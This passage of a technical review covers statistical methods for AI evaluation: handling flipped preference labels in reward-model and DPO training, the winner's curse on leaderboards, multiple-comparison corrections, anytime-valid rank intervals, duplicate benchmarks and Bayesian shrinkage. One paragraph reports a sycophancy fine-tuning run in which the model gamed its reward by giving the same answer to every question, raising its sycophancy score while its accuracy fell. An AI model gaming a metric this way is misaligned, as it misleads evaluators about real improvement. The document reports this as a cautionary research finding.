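Cross-fitting prevents a model from judging pairs it may have memorised. The evaluator splits the pairs into, say, five parts and judges each part with a model trained on the other four. Pairs that share a prompt must stay in the same part.

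A subtler error remains even then. A model that perfectly predicts noisy labels has learned how often annotators record a choice, not how often the choice is right. Its probability is

p_recorded = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and putting p_recorded into the formula in place of p counts the noise twice. If ε is 0.1 and the model predicts a 0.2 chance of the recorded label, the true p is 0.125 and the flip probability is 0.44. The uncorrected formula gives 0.31. Overconfident models err in the other direction, so the evaluator can't assume that the figure is too high or too low without checking it.

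### Three methods that handle flipped labels during training

Three 2026 papers handle suspect labels during training. Two modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, a quantity called the margin takes the place of the score lead. It measures how much training has raised the probability of the recorded choice relative to that of the rejected answer, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.

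Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, give each pair three weights that add up to 1: "clean", "flip" and "tie". Training then mixes the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label, and a loss that discourages any strong preference. The method subtracts the running average from each margin and divides by the running standard deviation to get z. The weights follow

flip weight / clean weight = constant × exp(−2z/τ)

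where τ is a setting. The flipped-label formula has the same shape, with odds of ε/(1 − ε) × exp(−d) for a recorded choice with a score lead of d. The important difference is the subtracted average. A pair with an average margin gets z = 0 even if the model firmly agrees with its label, and roughly half of all pairs have a negative z however few labels are flipped. Cho and colleagues say plainly that the weights are not calibrated probabilities.

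In experiments with deliberately flipped labels, the average flip weight was 0.265 when 5% of labels were flipped and 0.470 when 30% were. Both averages are higher than the fraction of labels flipped. Errors already in the data may explain part of the difference, since a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels. In a run with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.473 for the flipped labels and 0.197 for the rest. A flipped label had a higher weight than an unaltered one about 73% of the time, which is useful for ranking labels but too weak to classify many of them confidently.

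Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a likelihood much closer to the flipped-label formula. Each pair has a reliability w between 0 and 1, and the probability of its recorded label is

w × p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

If w is 1 − ε for every pair, this is the denominator of the formula. The method instead estimates a separate w for each pair, with a penalty that keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. A w of 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and a w of 0 reverses its label. The estimate depends on the penalty, so it is not the probability that the label is right. In the language-model experiments, the chosen settings kept w above 0.5 for suspect labels, so the method weakened those labels but never reversed them.

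The method detected planted flips much better in simulations than with a real language model. In simulations where annotators flipped only clear-cut pairs, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels, and 91% of the labels it flagged were flips. On 19,852 real preference pairs with 10 to 30% of labels flipped at random, it flagged only 30 or 31% of the flips and 11 to 13% of the other labels. Between 24% and 50% of the flagged labels were planted flips. If only planted flips count as errors, the average lfdr of the flagged labels was between 0.50 and 0.76, which is far too high to delete them automatically.

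Luo and colleagues also prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose an ideal analyst knows the true score difference d between two answers and considers a flip as likely as not. From one label, the analyst will misjudge whether it is flipped with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

When two answers differ by 2 points, a faithful annotator chooses the worse one 12% of the time. Identifying every flip among n labels requires a difference of about log n on every pair. For a million labels that is 13.8 points, a distance at which a faithful annotator would choose the worse answer about once in a million times. Real datasets contain many closer pairs, so no method can recover every flip from one label per pair, but an lfdr screen can still pick out the clear cases.

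SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, excludes suspect labels without estimating the probability that each is wrong. It takes single answers rated good or bad and matches them with the model's predictions, giving a match a higher penalty if the texts differ in meaning or the rating differs from the prediction. The method matches only a share κ of the total and leaves out the part with the highest penalties, so a "bad" label on an answer that resembles many "good" ones tends to drop out. The best κ was about one minus the noise rate. Setting κ to 0.8 excludes 20% of the data whether 5% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

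When some training labels were deliberately flipped, SelectiveRM predicted unaltered test labels better than ordinary training did on all three datasets. Its mean squared errors were 0.063, 0.107 and 0.057, compared with 0.083, 0.120 and 0.089 for ordinary training. The best competing method's errors were only slightly higher than SelectiveRM's, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062.

### Better training is not proof of better detection

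Success in training is poor evidence that a method has identified the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with their own method on data with flipped labels. Against ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, PLC-DPO won 54.0% of comparisons and their method won 54.1%. Yet when 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels were flipped, the planted flips received 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's correction, as they would if correction were random. Cho and colleagues found a clear association between correction and flips in their own runs. They tracked the weights during training, whereas Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the final model, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, PLC-DPO can evidently improve a model without identifying individual flips, perhaps because weakening every label a little prevents overconfidence.

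None of the three papers groups labels by estimated flip probability and checks whether, for example, 30% of the labels estimated at 0.3 are flipped. An evaluator could easily add this check by taking pairs on which several annotators agreed, flipping a random 10%, computing the cross-fitted formula for each pair, and counting the planted flips at each estimated probability. A good result would show that the formula can handle random flips, but real annotators' errors are rarely random.

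### Disagreement and error

The flipped-label formula assumes that every pair has a true preference that the annotator either reported or reversed, but many pairs have no true preference. Cho and colleagues examined 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, and found that the annotators were unanimous on only 4,413 (42%).

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and an annotator from the other 30% correctly records a preference for B. If the model has learned the real split, p is 0.3 for the recorded choice, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives a flip probability of 0.21. If the model is overconfident and puts p at 0.05, the flip probability rises to 0.68. A screen that reversed such labels would remove the minority's opinion from the data and make the next model even more confident.

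Ties can also be mistaken for flipped labels. Cho and colleagues planted pairs whose two answers had exactly equal scores, so neither direction was correct. The average tie weight was only slightly higher on these pairs than on other pairs (0.094 versus 0.084), while the flip weight increased much more (0.194 versus 0.127). A method that uses only one label and one margin has difficulty separating the two cases because an arbitrary choice between equal answers resembles a mistake.

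Collecting graded preference labels can help separate weak preferences from flipped labels, a distinction that is lost when annotators can only choose A or B. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", with a middle level for answers that are about equal or hard to judge. The model divides the range of possible score differences between two answers into bands, one per level, and learns the boundaries from the data. A weak preference then falls in a band near the centre, while a flipped label would appear as a strong preference for the wrong answer.

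Repeated labels help for the same reason. If five annotators judge a pair on which everyone truly agrees, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time, they will split three to two in about 8% of cases. If people's true preferences are divided 70 to 30 and the error rate is the same, that split will occur in about half of cases. With only one label per pair, nobody can tell the two situations apart, even after labelling a million more pairs once each. An evaluator with a fixed budget would learn more about errors by collecting five labels per pair on a random sample.

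### Biases that annotators and models share

If annotators tend to choose the longer of two answers even when the shorter one is better, a reward model trained on their labels will learn to prefer long answers too. Its preferences will then match the wrong labels, and the formula will give those labels a low flip probability. Cross-fitting does not help, because the other four fifths of the data contain the same bias. Most signals share a version of this fault, but here the bias can cause it without affecting most pairs, as long as it follows a pattern that the model can learn.

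Randomly planted label flips cannot expose this problem, because they follow no pattern. Two of the papers acknowledge it. Cho and colleagues warn that their margin may be misleading when the trained model and the frozen reference share systematic errors, and Pan and colleagues say their method may fail when noise shares the regularities of clean data. Detecting the problem requires evidence from outside the labels, such as judgments from experts who review a random sample without seeing the recorded choices, or results from perturbations that change only the suspected feature, such as length.

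The win rates of both DPO methods are open to the same doubt because both papers used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as their main judge. Cho and colleagues also used it as the separate reward model that checked the original labels. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, this model's confidence fell significantly under six of the ten perturbations on the chat subset. It rose by 0.38 standard deviations when answers became longer and by 0.49 when they gained Markdown structure. A method that teaches a policy to write long, well-formatted answers might therefore win more comparisons without making the answers better. Cho and colleagues also ran a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, in which PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 57% of 200 comparisons on one set of prompts and 61% of 80 on another.

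## Leaderboards and large experiment platforms

Published work on leaderboards usually corrects for far fewer than a million comparisons. At the small end, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on one benchmark, or 15 pairs. At the large end, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) ranks 395 models on each of six benchmarks, or about 467,000 pairs in all. None of the methods described here reports an lfdr. They instead produce results such as a corrected score for the winner or a range of plausible ranks, some of which come with guarantees that an estimated lfdr lacks.

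### Why the top score is too high

A benchmark score is a model's true accuracy plus sampling error, and that error is usually positive for the model at the top of the leaderboard. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 75% and each answers 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will average about 78%. If the models all answer the same questions, and half the variance comes from questions that are easy or hard for every model, that half shifts all ten scores equally and doesn't affect their ranking. The best score then averages about 77%, still two points too high.

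This is the winner's curse, and an lfdr doesn't correct it, because even a leader with a real lead can have an inflated score.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use resampling to estimate how much luck inflates the top score. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, with results for 173 models. They draw 268 tasks at random with replacement, find the model that scores highest on them, and record how far that score exceeds the model's score on all 500. After 5,000 draws they average these excesses and multiply by √(268/500), because luck affects scores less over 500 tasks than over 268. Each draw takes a task together with every model's result on it, so the method accounts for luck that the models share.

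The resamples have to contain fewer tasks than the benchmark. Equally good models get slightly different scores by chance, and resampling all 500 tasks would partly preserve those gaps as if they were real. Smaller resamples add more noise relative to the gaps, so the models' rankings vary more from one resample to the next.

Two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third system in 26.4%. These figures estimate how often each system would come first on a new set of tasks, not the probability that it is truly the best. Grouping systems whose plausible ranks overlap puts 13 of them in the leading tier.

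Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. Several models shared the leading tier on 12 of the benchmarks. The largest correction was for a set of 50 instruction-following tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the leading tier. Halving the inflation in the first-place score takes about four times as many tasks.

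Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark and rescoring the winners on the other half. It reduced the winner's average error across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. It worked less well on the 50 instruction-following tasks, where the error fell from 7.8 points to 3.2. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The winner's root-mean-square error fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction does not remove noise.

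The method treats tasks as independent, although SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 code repositories. When Xu and colleagues allowed results on tasks from the same repository to be correlated, the correction to the first-place score hardly changed, but the leading tier shrank from 13 systems to four. Twelve repositories are too few to determine which tier is right, so the estimate of how much the winner's score is inflated is more reliable than the list of systems that might deserve first place.

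### Tuning on the test set changes the null

The winner's curse is worse when developers use benchmark questions to choose a prompt. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that are no better than the default and reports the best one. If the 20 results are independent, the reported z-value is the largest of 20 draws from N(0,1). It averages about 1.9 and exceeds 3 in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.13% for a single prompt.

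In the earlier example of a million comparisons, the lfdr at z = 3 was 0.17. If every null result were instead the best of 20 attempts and the real differences were unchanged, the lfdr would rise to about 0.80. An analyst who knew that every developer had tried 20 prompts could use the correct null distribution. In practice the number of attempts varies and often goes unreported, so the null results come from a mixture of distributions. Prompts tested on the same questions also tend to succeed and fail together, so 20 attempts have the effect of a smaller number of independent ones.

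*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two tuning methods, random search and a program called DSPy, each produced a shortlist of prompts at each of four computing budgets. The researchers then evaluated each shortlist on separate questions. Their method, SIREN, splits these questions in half ten times. In each split, one half sets a weight for each prompt and the other half supplies the scores. The estimate is the weighted average over all ten splits.

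With random search on mathematics, the usual practice of reporting the best prompt's score overestimated the reference value by an average of 3.06 points. In 23 of 44 cases, it was also wrong about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. SIREN's average error was −0.01 points, and it was wrong about this in two cases.

This comparison favors SIREN because the reference is the expected score under SIREN's own weighting rule. With the settings used in the main experiments, that rule weights prompts almost equally. For example, if one prompt scores 35% and another scores 30%, their weights are 51% and 49%. The reference is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, whereas a developer would normally deploy the best prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in rules contributes to the gaps for the other methods.

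Another of their baselines gives a rough estimate of how much of this gap comes from the winner's curse, because it picks the best prompt on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half. Its results were still 2.25 points above the reference, which leaves about 0.8 of the original 3.06 points for the winner's curse. The same subtraction gives between 0.7 and 0.9 points for all four combinations of subject and tuning method. These estimates may be slightly too high, since choosing on half the questions can lead to a worse choice of prompt.

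SIREN's confidence intervals are conditional on the completed search. They describe how the estimate would vary with new questions, but not how it would vary if the developer reran the tuning and got a different shortlist.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Mandujano Reyes deals with the simpler case of several fixed models that answer the same questions. In a simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the usual threshold of 0.05 produced at least one false claim in 19% of runs. Six independent tests would have done so in 26%. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4%.

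The real example compares six models of about 7 billion parameters, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three is borderline, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033 when Mandujano Reyes fitted a statistical model that also accounts for the questions' subjects.

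Pairs that miss the Bonferroni cutoff may still differ, so the two rejected claims are not evidence of equality. The lfdr of those two comparisons might even be low, but 15 tests based on only five independent differences are far too few to estimate it.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained models to stop changing their answers to suit the user, and reported 166 tests in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05 to all 166 together, and 77 were significant. If the procedure's conditions hold, fewer than four of the 77 should be false positives on average, though Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the procedure does not identify which ones.

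The largest surviving p-value was 0.0228. How much to trust that result depends on how many other p-values are close to it. If half of the 166 null hypotheses are true, we would expect them to produce about 0.8 p-values between 0.013 and 0.023. If six of the 77 findings lie in that range, each has an lfdr of about 0.14, but if only two do, the lfdr is about 0.4. Benjamini-Hochberg would yield the same 77 findings at the same level in both cases.

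One of the significant results was not due to chance, but it would be misleading however low its lfdr was, because the model had not become more honest. In a run that used only part of the intended reward, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. The user therefore couldn't sway it, and under one prompt its sycophancy score improved by 24 points while its accuracy under pressure fell by 25.

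The knockoff method used to test HIV mutations could also screen the thousands of features (recurring patterns of internal activity) that researchers extract from a language model. The analyst scores how much better each feature predicts some behaviour than its artificial copy does, then chooses the lowest cutoff at which the number of scores below its negative, plus one, is at most a tenth of the number above it. With 200 scores above the cutoff and 19 below its negative, the list meets a 10% FDR target. But if 30 of the 200 lie just above the cutoff and 12 scores lie just beyond its negative, the symmetric-null bound for those 30 findings is 0.4. The null hypothesis is that a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. Two near-identical features can therefore both look useless, and a feature with a low lfdr may predict the behaviour without causing it.

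### Rank intervals for a leaderboard that people keep checking

Evaluators often watch results arrive and stop once the ranking looks clear. Standard rank intervals assume that results are checked only once, after a fixed number of questions. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times during an evaluation. Standard intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the same intervals were wrong in fewer than 4% of runs.

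Their alternative uses imaginary bets. To test whether model A is better than model B, a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction of their money on each question. The gambler wins if only A is right, loses if only B is right, and otherwise keeps the stake. If A is no better than B, the money can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the evaluator checks the results, so they can stop at any time.

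A gambler who stakes a quarter of their money each time passes 20 units after 14 straight wins. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction raises the target to 7,600 units, which takes 41 straight wins. Khosravi and Huo average five gamblers with different stakes for each pair. Because the comparisons are logically connected, their method considers every possible ordering of the models and eliminates an ordering when the average winnings against its claims reach 20. It reports only statements that are true in every remaining ordering. In the simulation of six equal models, the method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

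They tested the method on stored answers from 395 models, revealing the questions in random order. Halfway through the questions, the method had certified 86% of the real differences between models on MMLU and 26% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Among the 20 best models, whose scores are much closer together, it had certified 50% and 2%. Deciding whether each model belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, because most models are far from the top and their evaluations can stop early.

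The guarantee is much stronger than what an estimated lfdr offers. With at least 95% probability, every statement about every model is true at every moment, whatever the dependence between the models. However, the method provides no information about pairs it has not certified. It also appears very cautious, since only one of 900 runs on real data produced a false statement, although the guarantee allowed up to 5%. The evaluator has to fix the list of models in advance and can't choose questions in response to earlier answers.

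Early stopping would also make lfdr estimates too low if the analyst assumes that the z-values of null comparisons follow N(0,1). If evaluators stop each comparison once its lead looks large, the final z-values of null comparisons no longer follow that distribution.

### Duplicate benchmarks

Public collections often list the same benchmark more than once, or list several closely related ones. If every benchmark has equal weight, a model that is good at a duplicated benchmark gains an undeserved advantage. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this effect in a table of 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. The scores came from developers' published results and fill only 10.3% of the table's cells.

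Their method first fits a curve to each benchmark that relates a model's overall ability to its expected score, so that easy and hard tests share one scale. It then uses a language model to measure how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are, and gives each benchmark the weight

weight = 1 / (sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself)

A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1. Five identical entries with no other neighbours each have a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one.

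Lin and Lin added four exact copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, and recomputed the ranking each time. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights, 0.63 with density weights, and 5.9 when the ranking simply averaged standardised scores without the fitted curves. Some changes were much larger, and one model moved 44 places even with density weights.

The advantage disappeared when few models had scores for the copies. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the average movement was 0.68 places with equal weights and 0.76 with density weights. A model that reports only the original gets one fifth of the intended weight, because the other four fifths belong to copies it didn't report. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it reports, which cut the movement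 to 0.15 places.

Density weights make a ranking more stable, but not clearly more accurate. When Lin and Lin predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks, the difference between density weights and equal weights was too small to distinguish from zero. Two benchmarks with similar descriptions may still measure different things.

Duplicates distort an lfdr estimate in much the same way. Suppose an evaluator pools comparisons from 16 benchmarks of equal size, and one of them appears four more times under other names. Its share of the histogram rises from 6% to 25%. If its null z-values are unusually spread out, they will widen the fitted null for every other benchmark, although the copies add no new information. Removing exact copies solves the simplest case. For closely related benchmarks, an evaluator could apply similar weights when fitting the histogram, but nobody appears to have tested this.

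### Shrinkage on an experiment platform

Technology companies have faced the winner's curse for longer than AI evaluators have. Large online platforms run thousands of experiments at once, each comparing a changed product with the existing one, and they launch the changes that appear to work. Researchers at Meta described a correction in a short paper, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), and extended it in a longer paper with the same title (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026). Their work is the closest field experience to lfdr screening, because it also uses many past tests to judge a new one.

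The simple version, global shrinkage, assumes that true effects follow a normal curve centred on zero with variance τ, which the analyst estimates from past experiments. If an experiment's estimate has variance σ², the corrected effect is

corrected effect = observed effect × τ / (τ + σ²)

If the assumption is right, this needs no further adjustment for selection. Among experiments with an observed effect of exactly 2, either all pass the launch threshold or none do, so the threshold can't change the mix of true effects among them. Likewise, selecting tests by their z-values leaves the share of true nulls at each z-value unchanged, so a correct lfdr is as valid for the winners as for the other tests.

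Mudd and colleagues describe two situations in which the argument fails. In the first, a company tests a single change many times and estimates its effect from only the successful experiments. A developer who reports the best of 20 prompts does much the same thing. In the second, the company selects changes on both clicks and revenue but analyses only revenue, so the corrected revenue figures depend on a selection step that the analysis leaves out.

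Global shrinkage also depends heavily on the assumed normal curve. If a few changes have very large effects, it treats them mostly as luck. The hybrid version replaces τ with a value that grows with the observed effect:

(observed effect² + τ) / 4

If τ and σ² are both 1, the two versions give these corrected effects:

| Observed effect | Global shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
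| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |

The hybrid corrects small effects more than large ones. It uses each observation both as data and to loosen the assumption about that observation's true effect, so a result that is large through luck also gets a milder correction. Global shrinkage was therefore better in simulations where the true effects followed the assumed normal curve. When the true effects had very heavy tails, global shrinkage did worse than no correction, while the hybrid still improved on the raw estimates.

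The test on real data used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. On average, the raw estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths, the global shrinkage estimates by 1.121 and the hybrid estimates by 1.012, a 21% reduction from the raw error. The repeat results are also noisy, so no method could have brought the error to zero.

Mudd and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 90% intervals around the raw estimates covered 92% of the repeat results, and the intervals from the two shrinkage methods covered 91%. Severe selection should have pushed the coverage of the raw intervals well below 90%. The 167 experiments therefore support shrinkage as a way to improve average accuracy, but they hardly test it on extreme winners.

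Neither version gives an lfdr, because Meta's model, unlike adaptive shrinkage, has no spike at zero and so assigns no probability to "no effect". It does give a local false sign rate. In the table, this rate is about 7% for the hybrid at an observed effect of 2.

A simulation by Xu and colleagues shows why this kind of shrinkage should be checked before it is used on a leaderboard. They fitted one smooth distribution of accuracy to all 173 models on simulated versions of SWE-bench Verified and shrank each score towards it. This removed only 22% of the winner's bias, compared with 85% for their resampling method. The probable reason is that the distribution was wide, because it had to cover both very weak and very strong models, and so pulled the top score down by only 0.3 points. An lfdr estimate has the same weakness, because most decisions concern the edge of the list but the fitted curve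 is shaped mainly by data from the middle.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a more detailed alternative called *HiBayES*. This software framework is for hierarchical models, which estimate several levels of an evaluation together, such as questions within subjects and subjects within benchmarks. The estimate for a subject with few questions also draws on data from the other subjects, which moves it towards the overall average. This matters most when data are scarce, as they can be when a single attempt at a complex task costs hundreds of dollars.

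The framework uses counts of right and wrong answers rather than z-values, so it can handle tasks that a model always or never solves, for which the usual standard error is zero. Many tasks were of this kind in a test of four models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. A statistical model that let success rates vary between tasks fitted the results better than one that allowed only for ordinary sampling noise. In two simpler demonstrations, UK AISI compared one model across several benchmarks and two models across subdomains. The estimated differences between the two models were similar to those from conventional t-tests, but the framework gave a fuller account of the uncertainty. These demonstrations use real evaluations, in which nobody knows the models' true performance.

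UK AISI also states that HiBayES can compare many models or benchmarks "without requiring statistical adjustments". Meta's argument about selection supports this claim if the hierarchical model describes the true differences well and includes every result. The argument fails if developers submit only their best attempts, or if the hierarchical model assumes that near-copies differ from each other as much as unrelated models do. Meta could check its assumptions against 167 repeated experiments, but leaderboards rarely have comparable data.
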